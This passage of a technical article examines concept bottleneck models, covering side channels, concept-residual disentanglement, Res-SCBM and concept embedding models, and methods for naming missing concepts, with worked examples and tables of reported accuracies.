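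prediction = *F*(concept scores) + *R*(*v*)

*R* learns to correct the errors *F* leaves. In Shang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, adding *R* raised accuracy from 0.538 to 0.668, which closes about four fifths of the gap to the linear probe (0.700). But the concept set is as incomplete as before, and people can't judge whether the information *R* adds is pure or precise, because it has no name.

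The accuracy also doesn't show how much the model still relies on its concepts. Both terms are linear functions of *v*, so *R* could cancel *F* and replace it with a linear probe. Even partial overlap weakens interventions. Suppose the knee model gives the bone spur a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, and a side channel supplies the other half directly from the X-ray. The grade for the earlier example is still 0.45 + 0.4 + 0.45 = 1.3. When the radiologist rejects the spur, the grade falls to 0.85 instead of 0.4, because the correction doesn't change the side channel's output.

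### Separating the channel from the concepts

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call this problem concept-residual overlap ("residual" is another name for the side channel). They penalise the mutual information between the concepts and the side channel, then measure how much overlap remains, how important the concepts are to the prediction, and how well interventions work. According to their abstract, the penalty restores the model's reliance on its concepts without reducing predictive performance.

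*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) had already compared this penalty with two simpler methods. One penalises correlations between the concepts and the channel, and the other, whitening, rescales the activations to remove correlations. In training, the label predictor received true concept values and the label loss adjusted only the channel, so this loss did not push the concept scores to encode extra information about the label.

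On CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 superclasses of five classes each, so a model given only the superclass can be correct at most 20 per cent of the time. The researchers tested each model with the predicted superclass, the true superclass and the superclass of another image chosen at random. They also tested each model with the channel values from another image.

| Model | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Random concepts | Random channel |
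|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 11% | 20% | 1% | not applicable |
| Channel, no penalty | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| Mutual information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

Without a penalty, the model does almost as well with a random superclass as with its own prediction, so it hardly uses the concepts. Supplying the true concepts still raises its accuracy by 12 points. A small weight on the superclass is enough to decide between classes with close scores when the superclass is right, while a random superclass mostly favours classes that were unlikely to be chosen anyway. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that a successful correction does not by itself show that a model depends on its concepts.

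The mutual information penalty worked far better than the other two, probably because correlation captures only linear relationships. If the channel carried no information about the superclass, a random superclass would be right 1 time in 20, and accuracy would be about 83/20 = 4 per cent. The actual accuracy of 8 per cent is close to that, so the channel mostly encodes which of the five classes within a superclass an image belongs to.

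In the 2023 results, the penalised model was 67 per cent accurate on the knee X-rays, against 72 per cent for the unpenalised one and 69 per cent for a model with no channel. On the birds with species-level labels, the penalty reduced accuracy from 79 to 76 per cent, and the model still identified 19 per cent of the birds from random concepts. The claim that separation preserves accuracy therefore doesn't hold for every dataset in the earlier study.

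Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, switch off the sidechannel by replacing its value with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as the average over the training data. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the channel is off. They found low scores for existing models trained only for accuracy, and they propose adding to the training loss the difference between the model's outputs with the channel on and off.

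The score is easy to interpret, but it needs a larger test set than Debot and Marra suggest. They give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 58 to 62 per cent for a score of 60 per cent measured on 1,000 examples. The inequality they use, 2*e*^(−2*N*ε²) = 0.05, gives a margin ε of 4.3 points, so the interval should be about 56 to 64 per cent.

### Letting a correction reach the channel

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, take nearly the opposite approach to overlap. Their model, Res-SCBM, keeps some dependence between concepts and channel and uses it to update the channel after a correction. It treats the logits of both as one multivariate normal distribution, with a covariance for every pair. For one concept and one channel value, the update is:

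new channel mean = old mean + (covariance / concept variance) × (corrected logit − predicted logit)

If a person changes the concept's logit from −1 to 3, the logit rises by 4. With a covariance of 1 and a concept variance of 2, the channel's mean then rises by ½ × 4 = 2. With a covariance of 0, the mean does not change.

The training loss penalises direct links between pairs of variables to discourage accidental links. A second term penalises wrong labels when every concept has its true value, following an objective that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for keeping leakage benign. Marcou and colleagues measure label accuracy, the AUC of the concept scores, and how both change as they correct more concepts. The table gives label accuracy on two reduced concept sets before any correction.

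| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | AwA2 animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor, true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM, no channel | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Black-box baseline | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On the animals, Res-SCBM's accuracy is more than 15 points above what a linear predictor can get from the true concepts, so much of it must come from outside the nine concepts. On the birds, its apparent lead over the black-box baseline probably reflects some other difference between this experiment and the one with the full concept set, where the baseline reached 68.6 per cent. The baseline uses no concepts, so removing some can't have made it worse.

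When interventions corrected all 22 bird concepts, accuracy exceeded 90 per cent, more than the true concepts alone allowed. The extra loss term mattered most when the channel was large. With 500 channel values, a model trained without the term hardly responded to corrections, while one trained with it responded about as well as with 20. However, the term trains the model for almost exactly the situation that the test measures. Random concepts would be a stricter test of whether the model depends on its concepts, as the CIFAR-100 results show.

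A channel can also reduce accuracy when the concept set is already complete. The full set of 85 animal concepts determines the class, yet Res-SCBM remained less accurate than a linear predictor given the true concept values, even after every concept had been corrected.

### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model (CEM) has no separate channel. Instead, each concept's vector has room for information that a single number can't hold. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors from the image for each concept, one for the case where the concept is true (*c*⁺) and one for the case where it is false (*c*⁻). A scoring function turns the pair into a probability *p*, and the label predictor receives the mixture:

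concept vector = *p* × *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) × *c*⁻

If *c*⁺ = (2, 1), *c*⁻ = (0, 3) and *p* = 0.1, the mixture is (0.2, 2.8). If a person says that the concept is true, *p* becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (2, 1) instead. During training, the researchers randomly corrected a quarter of the concepts in this way so that the label predictor learned to respond to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that this design removes the need to choose between accuracy and interventions. One of their tests used celebrity photographs with six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. Six such concepts allow only 64 combinations, so the set was certainly incomplete, yet the CEM was about 5 percentage points more accurate than a similar network without concepts. Correcting concepts improved the CEM's predictions further but had little effect on hybrid CBMs, which add the same number of unlabelled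 values as a side channel. Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, also report that concept-based models with few labelled concepts can match or beat black-box models at predicting how long an aircraft engine will last.

The same experiments contain evidence of impurity. The researchers trained a CEM on 28 of the 112 bird concepts and then used its vectors to predict the other 84. The predictions were 94.3 per cent accurate, compared with 91.8 per cent for a hybrid CBM and roughly 90 per cent for always answering "absent". They took this as a sign that the vectors are more interpretable. But a pure representation of 28 concepts should contain no more information about the others than the true values of those 28 do, and the experiment didn't test how well those true values predict the others. The "white wings" vectors also clustered by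 species among birds that all had white wings, so they contained information about the label beyond whether the wings were white.

Parisini and colleagues used their information measures to confirm that CEM vectors contain information about the label beyond their concepts. The architecture makes this easy because both *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ depend on the image. A correction changes which of the two vectors the label predictor receives but not their contents, so the species can still be predicted from either. This probably also explains why CEMs tolerate a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the "incorrect" vector still holds useful information about the task.

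A CEM therefore gives up purity without changing completeness for the task. Its precision can also mislead, because a reader sees *p*, but the label depends on a vector whose other contents the explanation omits. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that, with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. Such a concept set can't fully explain the correct label, but it can still fully explain the model's own output. A hard CBM with too few concepts may often be wrong, but its concept values fully account for each wrong answer, so a person can trace the error.

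### Finding and naming the missing concepts

Res-CBM, the model by Shang and colleagues, uses unnamed vectors only as a temporary aid. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base bank of general words and words that ConceptNet links to the classes. Train a linear classifier on their CLIP scores.
2. Add a few unnamed vectors with random values. Train them, with a second linear classifier, to correct the errors that the first one leaves.
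3. Remove one unnamed vector. Create a new vector at the average of the base concepts' vectors, with some noise.
4. Train the new vector to improve the classification, while a penalty pulls it towards words in a large candidate bank.
5. Add the resulting concept to the base bank and repeat from step 3 until no unnamed vectors remain.

The penalty in step 4 is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the new vector and its *M* closest candidates. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way. Shang and colleagues chose *M* = 5 and gave the penalty a weight of 0.1. The procedure added 10 words for CIFAR-10 and 15 for CIFAR-100.

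They also tested it on the birds and on the five subsets of LAD, a collection of photographs with attribute labels. The last column gives the share of the initial gap to the linear probe that the new words closed.

| Dataset | Before | After | Linear probe | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD animals | 79.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 70% |
| LAD electronics | 77.1% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 35% |
| LAD fruit | 43.6% | 66.2% | 73.9% | 75% |
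| LAD hairstyles | 14.3% | 38.6% | 49.2% | 70% |
| LAD vehicles | 75.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 67% |
| Birds | 59.9% | 62.4% | 72.1% | 21% |
| Mean | 58.1% | 70.1% | 77.1% | 63% |

The published mean before the procedure is 0.5812, although the six values average 0.5821. The gains are large on most of the datasets, but they don't show that the new words supplied the missing meaning, because there is no comparison with adding the same number of random words.

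#### Does the vector mean the word?

A learned vector can be close to a word's vector and still respond to something else. For example, if the word "nectar" has the vector (1, 0) and the learned vector is (0.8, 0.6), their cosine similarity is 0.8. An image with the vector (0, 1) scores 0 for "nectar" but 0.6 for the learned vector. If most of the images that the new concept helps classify are like this one, the name "nectar" describes the wrong part of the learned vector.

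The penalty favours vectors that lie between words. Suppose five candidate words all have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other. A vector that matches one of them exactly has an average similarity of (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.68 to the five. A vector in the middle of the five averages √0.68 ≈ 0.82, so it gets a smaller penalty even though it matches none of them. With *M* = 1 the penalty would favour an exact match, but Shang and colleagues found that the search tended to get stuck at a single word when *M* was small.

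One remedy is to replace the learned vector with the word's own vector and measure accuracy again. The paper's equations don't include this step, but one of its experiments suggests that the researchers took it. When they gave the penalty a very low weight, the learned vectors were far from any word and accuracy fell, which they compare to choosing words at random. A vector that is free to fit the data should improve accuracy, so the fall makes sense if the final model used the words' own vectors.

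Replacement ensures that the score belongs to the word, but a score for "nectar" may still reflect the presence of a flower rather than nectar. To test this, people could label a few hundred images for the new concept and check whether its score ranks them correctly. They could also edit the flower out of a photograph of a honeybee and see whether the score falls.

If a new concept passes these checks, naming improves completeness and keeps the explanation readable. The candidate bank's single words keep the phrases pure, but the procedure chooses them by their position in CLIP's space, not by whether anyone can see what they describe. It also doesn't test whether the new scores are pure, and it can't name anything the candidate bank has no word for.

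### Estimating incompleteness from a side channel

The accuracy that a side channel adds is an unreliable estimate of how much a concept set lacks, because the gain can be much larger or smaller than the real gap. For PCBM-h on CIFAR-100, the estimate would be 0.668 − 0.538 = 0.130. The 2023 experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues show how the gain and the gap can differ, because they include results with both predicted and true concepts. The figures below are for a channel without a penalty.

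| Concept set | Predicted, no channel | Predicted, with channel | True, no channel | True, with channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 11% | 60% | 20% | 72% |
| Knee X-rays | 69% | 72% | 96% | 78% |
| Birds, species labels | 75% | 79% | 99% | 93% |
| Birds, photograph labels | 47% | 76% | 37% | 77% |

In the knee set and the species-labelled bird set, the true concept values are almost enough to determine the label. The channel adds 3 or 4 points of accuracy when the models use predicted concepts, so it must mainly be compensating for concepts that the model predicted wrongly rather than for missing ones. When the models receive true concepts, the channel lowers accuracy.

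The superclasses are incomplete, but estimates of the gap vary. The gap estimated using the channel is 49 points with predicted concepts and 52 with true ones, and the mutual information penalty raises the second estimate to 63. The concept set is the same each time, so the differences come from how well the model learned to use the channel. The gain of 40 points for the photograph-labelled birds is also ambiguous, because faulty annotations lower the accuracy achievable with the "true" values.

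A label predictor that is too simple also inflates the estimate. Debot and Marra give the example of a label that is the XOR of two concepts. A linear predictor gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the channel supplies *z*, which is 1 when both concepts are true and 0 otherwise, then *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 2*z* gives the right label every time. The channel adds 25 percentage points to accuracy, although no concept is missing.

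Leakage has the opposite effect, because a channel can add little when the concept scores already contain the missing information. On PartImageNet, the original CBM came so close to the black-box baseline that its 40 concepts would have looked nearly complete if a channel had been added.

A better way to estimate what the concept set lacks is to train two flexible label predictors on true concept values, give one of them the image as well, and compare their performance on held-out data. This avoids leakage and errors in the predicted concepts, but it still requires reliable annotations. The difference in performance can also reflect information that no developer would want to add to the concept set, such as which machine took an X-ray.
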